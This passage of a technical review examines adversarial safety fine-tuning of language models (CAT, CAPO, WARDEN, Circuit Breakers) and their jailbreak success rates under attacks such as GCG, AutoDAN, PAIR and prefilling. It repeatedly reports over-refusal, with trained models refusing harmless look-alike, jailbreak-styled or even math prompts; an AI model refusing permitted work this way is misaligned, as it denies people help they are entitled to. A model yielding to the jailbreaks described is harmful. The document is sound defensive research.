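This can't be the whole explanation, because R2D2 worked. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The two methods use different attacks and settings, and an implementation can apply the formula to each token separately, which changes its effect. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 and each of the next two tokens 0.95. CAT's term pushes on the three tokens' logits with strengths of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.05, so it mostly affects an opening that the model already avoids. R2D2's term, applied token by token, pushes with strengths of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.95, so it mostly affects the continuation. Xhonneux and colleagues' negative result is therefore weak evidence against the token-by-token version, unless that is the one they tried.

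### Why the away term can dominate

The toward term cannot fall below zero, but the away term, $\log p$, has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful reply from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers CAT's away term by 4.6, while raising the probability of a refusal from 0.5 to 1 lowers the toward term by only 0.69. The first change has almost no practical value, but it reduces the loss more.

The away term can outweigh the loss on benign data. CAT gives the away term a weight of 0.5, so lowering the log-probability of a harmful reply from −5 to −25 reduces the total loss by 10. The total loss would still fall if the same change made a benign answer up to 22,000 times less likely ($e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$). In preliminary experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues saw the away term dominate training, and the models in which it fell furthest generally stopped answering benign requests. They noticed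 similar problems with the toward term.

There is some evidence that training against harmful replies can also affect harmless ones. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) took a harmless request for a blog post about a programming library and measured the loss of an answer beginning "Sure, here's a blog post". The loss was extremely high for models trained with CAT, latent adversarial training and a third defence, Circuit Breakers. The paper suggests that the training data probably contained affirmative replies in this format. An away term on such replies could explain the high loss, since the model can satisfy the term by avoiding the word "Sure" everywhere. However, Circuit Breakers instead reroutes the model's internal representations of harmful inputs, according to *HARC* (2026), a paper on another safety fine-tuning method. The format of the data may therefore matter more than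 the exact training loss.

This can also make a low attack success rate weaker evidence of safety. Almost all the target replies in HarmBench begin with "Sure, here", so a model that has learned to avoid this opening can resist an attack without becoming much safer. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* cites earlier work in which adapting the targets to each model made attacks more effective.

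### Cut-offs

CAT limits both terms with cut-offs. If $L'$ is the original value of a term and $c$ its cut-off, the rule that fits the authors' description is

$$L = \begin{cases} L' & \text{if } L' \ge c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L' & \text{if } L' < c \end{cases}$$

The default cut-offs are 0.5 for the toward term and −5 for the away term. If a harmful reply has a log-probability of −8, the away term is $0.999 \times (-5) + 0.001 \times (-8) = -5.003$. Reducing the log-probability to −9 would lower the term by only 0.001, so there is almost no gradient to push it further. At a log-probability of −3, the term is −3 and the full gradient applies.

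The formula in the CAT paper has the inequality reversed, so it reduces the gradient when $L'$ is above the cut-off. This is almost certainly a misprint. Xhonneux and colleagues write that the cut-offs prevent over-optimisation, and their appendix describes clamping values *below* a threshold. Under the printed rule, a refusal with a probability of 0.02 would have its toward loss cut from 3.91 to 0.503, so the model would learn almost nothing from an attack that worked and would learn at full strength only from prompts it already refused.

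The CAPO settings, an away cut-off of −∞ and a toward cut-off of 0, also support the corrected inequality. Under it, neither cut-off ever takes effect, which makes sense because CAPO's loss has its own stopping point. The printed inequality would make the toward cut-off suppress almost every example.

The paper also leaves unclear whether $L'$ is a sum or an average over the tokens of a reply, and neither reading suits both cut-offs. If it is a sum, a 20-token harmful reply reaches the −5 cut-off when each token still has a probability of 0.78, so the away term stops far too early. If it is an average, a seven-token refusal can reach the 0.5 cut-off even when its first token has a probability of only 0.03, provided the other six are certain. Anyone reimplementing CAT from the paper alone has to guess which is meant, and the choice changes how strongly the model learns to refuse.

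### CAPO: a preference with a target

CAPO doesn't need cut-offs because it trains the model to prefer the safe reply by a fixed margin. It first measures how far the model's preference has moved from that of the original model, whose weights are $\theta_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\tilde y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

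The loss is the squared distance from a target:

$$\ell_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

This squared loss comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The better-known direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so it always rewards a stronger preference. IPO's loss is zero at $h = 1/(2\beta)$ and rises on both sides, so training pushes $h$ back down if it overshoots that value. Xhonneux and colleagues chose IPO because it is less prone to overfitting. The comparison with $\theta_0$ also keeps the model close to its original version.

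With $\beta = 0.25$, the target is 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the ratio of the safe reply's probability to the harmful one's must rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the target is 1 nat, or a factor of about 2.7.

The paper prints CAPO's loss with a minus sign in front, which doesn't fit the squared form because minimising the negative of a square would drive $h$ as far from the target as possible. The sign is probably left over from the DPO version, where training has to maximise $\log\sigma(\beta h)$.

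CAPO applies the attack only to the model in training. The original model sees the plain prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacking both made training unstable in the DPO setting, and suggest that the original model's probabilities on the plain prompt are roughly the right ones to aim for. Rearranging the condition $h = 1/(2\beta)$ shows what this choice implies:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)} = \log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(\tilde y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

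The trained model's preference for the safe reply under attack should equal the original model's preference without an attack, plus the margin. Suppose the original model gives the safe reply a log-probability of −6 and the harmful reply −4. The attack changes these to −9 and −2, so $h = (-9+6)-(-2+4) = -5$, and with $\beta = 0.25$ the loss is $(-5-2)^2 = 49$. When training has reduced the loss to zero, the two replies are equally likely under attack, which is an improvement but does not make the model refuse reliably.

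CAPO should therefore work best on models that already refuse plain harmful requests. The results in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) fit this prediction. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 2.5% of plain harmful requests before CAPO training, and none of four types of test attack succeeded against it afterward. Mistral-7B answered 80% of plain harmful requests before CAPO training and still answered 67.5% afterward.

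The Mistral model trained by Xhonneux and colleagues was much more robust than the retrained one, but less helpful. GCG succeeded on 20% of requests against their model and 55% against the retrained one. Their model answered 64% of harmless test queries, and the retrained one answered 97.5%. A smaller $\beta$ would produce this kind of difference, but this can't be checked in the original paper, because its text has only the placeholder "X" where the value for Mistral should be. For Phi-3-mini, the text gives 0.5, but the table of settings gives 0.25.

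A separate experiment on Gemma-2B shows how strongly $\beta$ controls the balance. As Xhonneux and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, the loss that GCG reached fell from 6.1 to 0.8, so the model became easier to attack. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test rose from about 0.25, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions, to 0.38. (The value of 0 can't be literal, since the margin would be infinite.)

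CAPO can do better than CAT when the settings suit the model. On Phi-3-mini, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on all 40 test requests against CAPO, while PAIR succeeded on 40% of them against CAT. The CAPO-trained model also answered 90% of the harmless queries, compared with 65% for the CAT-trained model. On Gemma-2B, however, GCG succeeded more often against CAPO (17.5%) than against CAT (5%). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two methods also differ in their data, number of epochs and, for some models, perturbation radius.

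CAPO's target also depends only on the ratio between the likelihoods of the two replies. The model can reach it by making the harmful reply less likely without making the refusal more likely, and some third reply can then become the most likely one. CAT's toward term, by contrast, directly trains the model to make the refusal more likely.

### WARDEN: more weight on the hardest examples

CAT and CAPO average the refusal loss over the harmful examples in a batch, so a few successful attacks can have little effect on the loss when most attacks fail. WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gives more weight to examples with a high loss. It leaves the attack and the utility loss unchanged.

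For a batch of $B$ harmful examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_B$, WARDEN looks for the weights $q_i$ that make the average loss worst, but limits how uneven they can be:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q:\; \text{KL}(q\,\|\,u) \le r} \; \Big[\sum_i q_i L_i - \kappa\, \text{KL}(q\,\|\,u)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the uniform distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far $q$ is from $u$. Zhang and colleagues write the limit $r$ as $\epsilon$, but it is unrelated to the perturbation radius. The small constant $\kappa$ discourages uneven weights and keeps the calculation stable.

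Searching over all possible weights would be awkward, but the inner maximum has an equivalent form with a single unknown, $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda r + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_i e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

The gradient of this expression with respect to the model's weights is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses. The weight of each example is

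$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)}}$$

If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88 when $\lambda+\kappa = 1$, and 0.45 and 0.55 when $\lambda+\kappa = 10$. A small $\lambda+\kappa$ therefore concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss, while a large one weights all examples almost equally.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of setting $\lambda$. One learns it slowly alongside the model, starting from 5, and the other solves for the best value on every batch. In the example with losses of 1 and 3, the second method with a limit of $r = 0.1$ gives $\lambda+\kappa \approx 2.1$ and weights of 0.28 and 0.72. If the losses are closer together, $\lambda$ falls and the weights become more sensitive to the remaining differences.

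WARDEN may also act as a soft cut-off for CAT's away term. If the model already gives a harmful reply a very low probability, that example has a low loss and receives little weight while the model is still vulnerable on other examples in the batch. This cut-off stops working once all the losses in the batch are similarly low.

The table gives each model's average ASR over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, and the share of 40 harmless queries that the model answered. Zhang and colleagues retrained all of these models.

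| Model and base method | ASR, base | ASR, learned λ | ASR, λ solved per batch | Harmless answered, base | Harmless answered, learned λ | Harmless answered, λ solved per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62% | 19.75% | 12.13% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12% | 38.63% | 20.63% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
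| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 3.88% | 6.25% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10% | 5.62% | 5.75% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.63% | 7.75% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% | 65% | 100% |

WARDEN lowered the average ASR in every case where it was not already zero. The best result was on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where solving for $\lambda$ more than halved the ASR and the model answered only one fewer harmless query. WARDEN also lowered the ASR relative to the released MixAT models, from 1.25% to 0% on Zephyr-7B and from 3.125% to 1.25% on Llama-3-8B, though comparing a new training run with somebody else's released model is less reliable.

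The result for Zephyr-7B with CAPO is much worse than its ASR suggests. The number of harmless queries the model answered fell from 39 of 40 to 19, yet it still complied with 7 of 40 plain harmful requests. In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues name the Llama-3 model that answered 65% of harmless queries as the main exception to WARDEN's good trade-off, but they don't discuss the larger fall on Zephyr.

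The fall probably occurred because CAPO has no benign examples to counteract the extra weight on difficult harmful ones. This explanation is incomplete, since Mistral-7B lost almost nothing under the same method and Llama-2-7B answered more harmless queries than before. The Llama-3 model also became over-cautious despite being trained with a utility loss.

Some of the gains may come from tuning or chance. Zhang and colleagues chose $r$, $\kappa$ and the treatment of $\lambda$ separately for each model and base method, with $r$ ranging from 0.05 to 0.8, while the base methods kept their inherited settings. They tuned on validation data, not the test requests, but they still tried more configurations for WARDEN than for the base methods. For Mistral-7B with CAPO, an $r$ of about 0.1 gave the lowest ASR, and larger values made the model less robust, perhaps because a few examples then dominated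 training.

The experiments on $\lambda$ also suggest that results vary between training runs. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, holding $\lambda$ at 5 gave an average ASR of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without WARDEN, while learning it from the same starting value gave 36.9%. The learning rate for $\lambda$ was only 0.001 and CAPO trains for a few hundred updates, so the learned value probably stayed fairly close to 5. The change in $\lambda$ alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 17 points.

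A harmful example may also deserve more influence because it teaches the model something the other examples don't. WARDEN would give more weight to several high-loss examples even if they all taught the model the same thing. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, addressed this redundancy in ordinary fine-tuning on fixed jailbreak prompts. They collected 1,494 prompts from 32 papers and found that prompts from differently worded families of attack often produced similar activations in Mistral-7B. They then selected small training sets by repeatedly adding the prompt whose activations were furthest from those of the prompts already chosen.

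After training on a set with 100 selected jailbreak prompts, the model explicitly refused 498 of about 2,000 test jailbreaks, compared with 461 after random selection. The selected sets did better at all six sizes tested, from 50 to 100 prompts, and on both test benchmarks, but never by more than 37 refusals, or about 2 percentage points. Selecting prompts this way might combine well with WARDEN, which can only reweight the examples it has. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, emphasising the hardest known examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

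### What a fixed refusal teaches

R2D2, CAT and CAPO all use one fixed refusal for every harmful prompt. This makes the data easy to prepare, and the model can learn the reply quickly. After a little training, the model reliably completes the refusal once it has started, and only has to learn when to start it. The toward term is then little more than a loss on the first token. For example, suppose a seven-token refusal starts with "Sorry", which has a probability of 0.02, and each later token has a probability of 0.99 given the tokens before it. The total toward loss is 3.97, of which "Sorry" accounts for 3.91.

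Kang and colleagues assume that the choice between complying and refusing is largely concentrated in the first generated token, and use the activations at that position to represent it. They do not test this assumption separately, but it agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. This dependence on the first few tokens is a weakness, and a fixed refusal is likely to reinforce it. The toward term never shows the model how to recover after it has begun a harmful answer, so recovery is left entirely to the away term.

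A fixed refusal also creates a problem for CAPO, which compares the probability of one particular sentence before and after training. A model that reliably refuses with "I cannot help with this request" may give a low probability to a fixed refusal such as "Sorry, I can't do that". CAPO then underestimates how strongly the original model preferred to refuse, and bases its target on that underestimate. DPO has the same problem, and the DPO paper recommends first fine-tuning the original model on the preferred replies.

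Varied refusals would make it harder for the model to satisfy the toward term by reciting one sentence, but variety alone would teach it more ways to say no without teaching it to read the request more carefully. If the data contain eight equally common refusals with different openings, and nothing in the prompt indicates which one to use, the toward loss cannot fall below $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ on average. If the loss is a sum over tokens, a toward cut-off of 0.5 would then be pointless because the average loss could never get that low.

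Refusals that depend on the prompt are more promising. If the safe reply has to name what the user asked for, the model can no longer achieve a perfect toward term with one constant answer, as it can in CAT. It could still refuse every request by naming its subject, so training would still need a utility loss. In Kim and Kim's experiments, training on refusals that named the requested act roughly doubled compliance with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with training on the usual apology and reason. But their training involved no attacks, and longer refusals might weaken the pressure on the first token, which is what makes a fixed refusal so easy to learn.

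Some recent methods use more than one refusal. *HARC* trains Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the harmful prompts in the Circuit Breakers dataset, paired with the refusals released with them. Its plain fine-tuning baseline uses the same data, so comparing the two measures the effect of *HARC*'s additional loss, not the effect of the refusal text. Measuring the effect of the text would require changing only the refusals and keeping the attack, the loss and the benign data the same.

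## The utility loss and the benign data behind it

The utility loss, which preserves the model's behaviour on benign prompts, takes four main forms, and each holds something different in place.

| Form | Loss on a benign prompt | Lowest when | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')$ | the model reproduces the dataset's answers | R2D2, CAT, LAT on Llama 2 |
| KL penalty | $\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$ | its predictions match the original model's | LAT on Llama 3 |
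| Representation penalty | $\|h_{\theta_0}(x') - h_\theta(x')\|_2$ | its activations match the original model's | Circuit Breakers |
| Implicit reference | none | its preference on harmful prompts has shifted by a set margin | CAPO |

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original model's weights and $h$ for the activations at chosen layers.

### Cross-entropy and KL

Fu and Wang describe the cross-entropy term as a way to retain the usefulness of the pretrained model, but the pretrained model does not appear in the formula. The loss depends only on how probable the dataset's answers are. If those answers follow a distribution $q$, the average loss has two parts:

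$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big] = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the model, so training can only lower the loss by bringing the model's predictions closer to the dataset's. The KL penalty replaces $q$ with the original model's predictions. An implementation would normally compare the two models token by token along the dataset's answers. The answers then only supply context, so their quality matters less.

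An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an answer to a benign prompt can start with one of three words, and the answer in the dataset starts with "Here".

| | Original model | Drifts towards refusing | Adopts the dataset's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "Here" | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
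| Cross-entropy | 1.20 | 1.79 | 0.11 |
| KL penalty | 0 | 0.37 | 1.08 |

Cross-entropy and the KL penalty both rise when the model drifts towards refusing. When the model adopts the dataset's style, cross-entropy falls almost to zero, but the KL penalty rises because the model has nearly stopped using its old opening. Over a whole dataset, cross-entropy also pushes the model towards the dataset's length, tone and formatting, which can make the model worse if its own answers were better than the dataset's. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that CAT's utility data may shift the model's predictions on unrelated tasks.

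The two losses also differ in when they take effect. Cross-entropy changes the weights from the first update, even without any refusal training. The KL penalty has a gradient of zero at the start and counteracts drift only once the predictions have moved. For small changes, the penalty grows with the square of the change, so slight drift adds almost nothing to the loss.

Sheshadri and colleagues used cross-entropy for their Llama 2 experiments and the KL penalty for Llama 3. They write that the KL penalty generally gave better results, and they suspect it helps most when the benign data are poor relative to the model, but they don't publish a side-by-side comparison. With their full method, the score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, fell from 0.633 to 0.586 on Llama 2 and from 0.839 to 0.829 on Llama 3. This fits their claim, but the two results come from different models as well as different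 losses. Cross-entropy is also unlikely to explain the whole drop on Llama 2, because plain refusal training with the same utility loss left the score at 0.632.

The KL penalty preserves the original model's faults along with its strengths. If the original model refuses a harmless prompt, the penalty pushes the trained model to keep refusing it. Training with cross-entropy on a good answer could correct that refusal.

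Sheshadri and colleagues used a preference loss on benign data for a different task, removing hidden backdoors. The loss compares a helpful and an unhelpful reply to the same prompt, and it falls as the model prefers the helpful one more strongly than the original model did. Because it rewards the model for improving on the original rather than matching it, it could in principle offset some of the damage from refusal training, but their jailbreak experiments don't use it.

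### Penalising changes in activations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) applies both parts of the objective to activations. The method, which they present as an alternative to adversarial training, does not use attacks during training. On harmful text, it pushes the model's activations to be perpendicular to the original model's, which disrupts the harmful reply as the model writes it. On benign text, a "retain loss" penalises the distance between the old and new activations.

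If training changes neither the activations at some layer nor the layers after it, the output cannot change. When the activations do change, the distance between the old and new ones is a crude measure of the effect on the output. A small change can alter the next word if the later layers are sensitive to its direction, while a larger one in another direction may have no effect. The KL penalty measures only changes in the output.

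At step $t$ of $T$, Zou and colleagues multiply the loss on harmful text by $c(1 - t/2T)$ and the retain loss by $c\,t/2T$, where $c$ is a constant. The retain loss starts with no weight and ends with the same weight as the loss on harmful text. Starting at zero does little harm, because the trained model is still identical to the original, so the retain loss would be zero anyway.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced the average ASR over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 on a ten-point scale. But the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, so answer quality on a benchmark can evidently stay almost constant while refusals nearly triple.

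The benign data for this experiment combined UltraChat with XSTest and, for Llama 3, some examples of refusals. Refusals belong in this data because they are part of the behaviour that the retain loss is supposed to preserve. Without them, the model became more robust but less capable. Because the training data included XSTest, XSTest is no longer a fair test of over-refusal for these models.

### CAPO's implicit reference

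CAPO has no separate utility loss and uses no benign data. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that comparing the trained model with the original implicitly limits the KL divergence between them, which stops the trained model from learning to refuse everything.

This protection is indirect, because CAPO evaluates its loss only on harmful prompts. It helps on benign prompts mainly because training stops once the preference for the safe reply reaches its target. How much benign behaviour changes before then depends on how far the model started from the target and how strongly changes on harmful prompts carry over to benign ones.

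In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, CAPO did not lower scores on common benchmarks more than CAT did, so the indirect protection can be enough. But it is less dependable than an explicit loss on benign prompts. For example, after training with the WARDEN version of CAPO, Zephyr-7B answered fewer than half of the harmless test queries.

None of these papers compares all four forms on the same model with the same attack and data, so they don't show which form preserves behaviour best.

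### Why ordinary chat leaves a gap

A utility loss is more likely to protect harmless prompts outside its dataset if the model processes them more like the benign examples than like the harmful ones.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, make this precise by asking how a training step on one prompt changes the reply to another. If a step of size $\eta$ raises the log-probability of a refusal $r$ on a harmful prompt $x$, then to a first approximation its effect on a different prompt $x'$ is

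$$\Delta \log p_\theta(r \mid x') \approx \eta \; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

Refusal spreads from a harmful prompt to $x'$ if their gradients point in similar directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $x'$ is a harmless look-alike whose gradient has a dot product of 0.8 with the harmful prompt's, and that training on an ordinary chat example offsets only 0.1 of this. Eight chat examples would then cancel the effect of one harmful example. A single benign example much closer to the look-alike could be enough.

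Lu and colleagues estimated a version of this similarity for the first token of the reply, using 25 prompts of each kind. Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes were particularly similar, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed this. But the look-alikes were also more similar to general prompts than general prompts were to each other. Training on ordinary chat should therefore offset some of the harmful examples' influence on the look-alikes, but not all of it.

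Their baseline models fit this explanation. All three were trained on 20,000 instructions and answers from Alpaca, a general dataset, plus 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals, and all three refused more than 20% of the look-alikes. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms for part of the training.

Adversarial training may add to the problem. CAT and LAT perturb every harmful prompt but no benign ones, so a model could lower both losses by treating the perturbation as a sign of harm. Neither paper tests for this, but experiments with written jailbreaks have produced a very similar mistake.

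### Benign prompts written like jailbreaks

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) uses prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, both wrapped in role play, hypothetical scenarios or invented personas.

For each of 5,000 harmful prompts, they sampled 64 replies from the model they were about to train and had three classifiers vote on whether each reply was harmful. They kept the prompts that produced both harmful and safe replies, which left 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the share of harmful replies to measure each prompt's difficulty, and a randomly chosen safe reply from the same model as the training target.

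They then trained one version on the harder half of these prompts and another on a random half. Two mixed versions used the same harmful prompts in the same order, but alternated them one for one with benign prompts in jailbreak style. They trained the control only on plain benign prompts. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | Refuses jailbreak-style benign prompts, WildJailbreak | Refuses jailbreak-style benign prompts, WildGuardMix | Refuses plain benign prompts |
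|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hard, mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random, mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Without benign data, the model learned to refuse prompts because of their jailbreak style. It rejected 74% to 84% of harmless prompts written in that style, and about a third of plain harmless ones. Mixing in benign data reduced these rates to 30–51% and 14–17%, while the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak rose by 3 points for the hard prompts and by 4.8 points for the random ones. The 3-billion-parameter model behaved similarly but was more cautious. Mixing reduced its refusals of jailbreak-style benign prompts from 90–94% to 52–72%, and its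 ASR rose from about 1% to 3.4% with hard prompts and 6.8% with random ones.

On the two WildJailbreak measures, the original 8-billion-parameter model and its four versions trained on harmful prompts are all on the Pareto frontier, since each one with a lower ASR also refuses more. This contradicts Gupta and colleagues' claim that the mixed models have strictly better trade-offs than the others. Mixing moved the model along the frontier to a more useful trade-off. Going from the original model to the random mixed version adds about 2 points of refusals for each point of ASR removed. Going from the random mixed version to the hard mixed version adds about 7, and going from the hard mixed version to the unmixed random version adds about 15.

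On WildGuardMix, however, the random mixed version did worse than the original model on both measures. Its ASR was higher (4.4% against 3.2%), and it refused almost twice as many of the jailbreak-style benign prompts. The smaller model's ASR on WildGuardMix, by contrast, fell from 6.5% to 3.8%.

The benign targets combine features of cross-entropy and the KL penalty. Gupta and colleagues sampled four replies from the original model to each benign prompt and trained on one that was not a refusal. If they had kept the refusals, $q$ in the cross-entropy formula would have been the original model's distribution, and the average loss would have equalled the KL penalty plus a constant. Training only on the non-refusals preserves the model's style and teaches it to answer harmless prompts that it sometimes refused before.

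One sample per prompt is a noisy substitute for the full KL penalty, though. The control trained on the original model's replies to plain benign prompts, so on average its behaviour should hardly have changed. But its refusals of jailbreak-style benign prompts rose by 8 to 10 points, and its ASR on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. Sampling noise may not be the only cause, but the result shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety and increase over-refusal at the same time.

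The experiment also does not show how much the jailbreak style of the benign prompts matters. No version combined the harmful prompts with plain benign ones, so any benign data might have produced some of the improvement. The harmful prompts were also chosen only once, against the original model, so this was ordinary fine-tuning on jailbreaks rather than adversarial training. A benign set that balances a fixed collection of jailbreaks might not balance attacks that change throughout training.

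### Harmful prompts with the harm removed

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing which benign prompts work. They argue that refusal training attaches refusals to everything in a harmful prompt, including its harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers. One training prompt is about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. With the harm removed, it becomes a request for the steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

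To produce such prompts, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and write a version that kept those events. If GPT-4o declined to answer the new version, they repeated the process. They also rewrote the result at three levels of similarity, from a close paraphrase to a much vaguer request.

Xue and colleagues started with an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which other developers had fine-tuned to comply, so it initially refused almost nothing. After training on harmful data alone, it refused all of the harmless versions. When training gave the benign loss four times the weight of the refusal loss, the model still refused 71% of them, but only 45% of the vaguest rewrites.

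To fix this, they use the harmless versions as the benign training data. The table compares 248 of these matched prompts with about 22,000 Alpaca examples, for uncensored variants of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Of the four benign sets, Koala contains general user prompts, GSM8K contains school math problems, and the other two contain requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and benign data | Refuses Koala | Refuses JailbreakBench (benign) | Refuses GSM8K | Refuses OR-Bench (hard) | ASR, SorryBench | ASR, HEx-PHI |
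|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 5.0% | 10% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% | 84.6% |
| Llama, Alpaca | 57.2% | 96% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Llama, matched | 21.1% | 56% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen, before training | 3.3% | 6% | 0% | 10.4% | 90.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 43.3% | 90% | 30.4% | 99.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, matched | 15.0% | 75% | 0% | 51.6% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

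The matched prompts led to far fewer refusals on every benign set, but also to a slightly higher ASR. The Alpaca results are suspiciously bad, though. A model that has trained on thousands of ordinary instructions should not refuse 96% of school mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues also combined Alpaca with refusals, and their Llama 3 model still answered 59% to 94% of the prompts in five sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Something in Xue and colleagues' setup, perhaps the weighting or the number of updates, probably made Alpaca much less effective than it could have been. If so, the advantage of matched prompts is smaller than it appears in the table.

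A second experiment is more convincing because it doesn't depend on Alpaca. Xue and colleagues trained the Llama model on the more distant rewrites instead of the matched prompts. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% with rewrites at the middle distance and to 60.3% with the vaguest ones, while ASR on SorryBench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. The vaguest rewrites led to about as many refusals on Koala as Alpaca did, though Alpaca is almost 90 times as large as the matched set. Similarity to the harmful data seems to matter more than quantity for reducing refusals, although the more similar data again made the model somewhat less robust.

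Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level of the untrained model, but this is true in only 2 of the 20 comparisons they report across four training setups. They count refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a useless answer to a benign prompt counts as compliance, and a harmless answer to a harmful prompt counts as a successful attack.

The harmful test prompts in the table are plain requests, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. For Llama 2, however, Xue and colleagues also measured ASR after forcing the model to begin its reply compliantly. Under this attack, ASR on SorryBench fell from 47.6% before training to 25.1% with matched data and 18.2% with Alpaca. The refusal rate on JailbreakBench's benign prompts was 39% with matched data and 92% with Alpaca. The matched data therefore kept most of the protection against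 this one attack and avoided most of the extra refusals.

### Separating similar prompts before refusal training

Choosing better benign data is meant to counteract the similarity between harmful prompts and their look-alikes without reducing it. Lu and colleagues instead try to reduce the similarity, in a short training stage before the model learns to refuse anything.

This stage, which they call contrastive refinement, uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest. A contrastive loss pulls together middle-layer activations from prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those from different kinds, acting most strongly on the pairs the model confuses most. The later layers stay frozen. Under some simplifying assumptions, Lu and colleagues prove that the gradient similarity between two prompts is then at most a weighted product of their activations plus a small error.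 Pushing the activations apart lowers this bound, and they also measured a substantial drop in the similarity itself.

They then ran standard refusal training with the same 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts as in their baseline. For another comparison, they skipped the contrastive stage and added the XSTest look-alikes to the refusal training data.

| Model | Measure | Baseline | Look-alikes added to data | Contrastive stage |
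|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answers OR-Bench look-alikes | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safe replies to harmful prompts | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers OR-Bench look-alikes | 34% | 53% | 71% |
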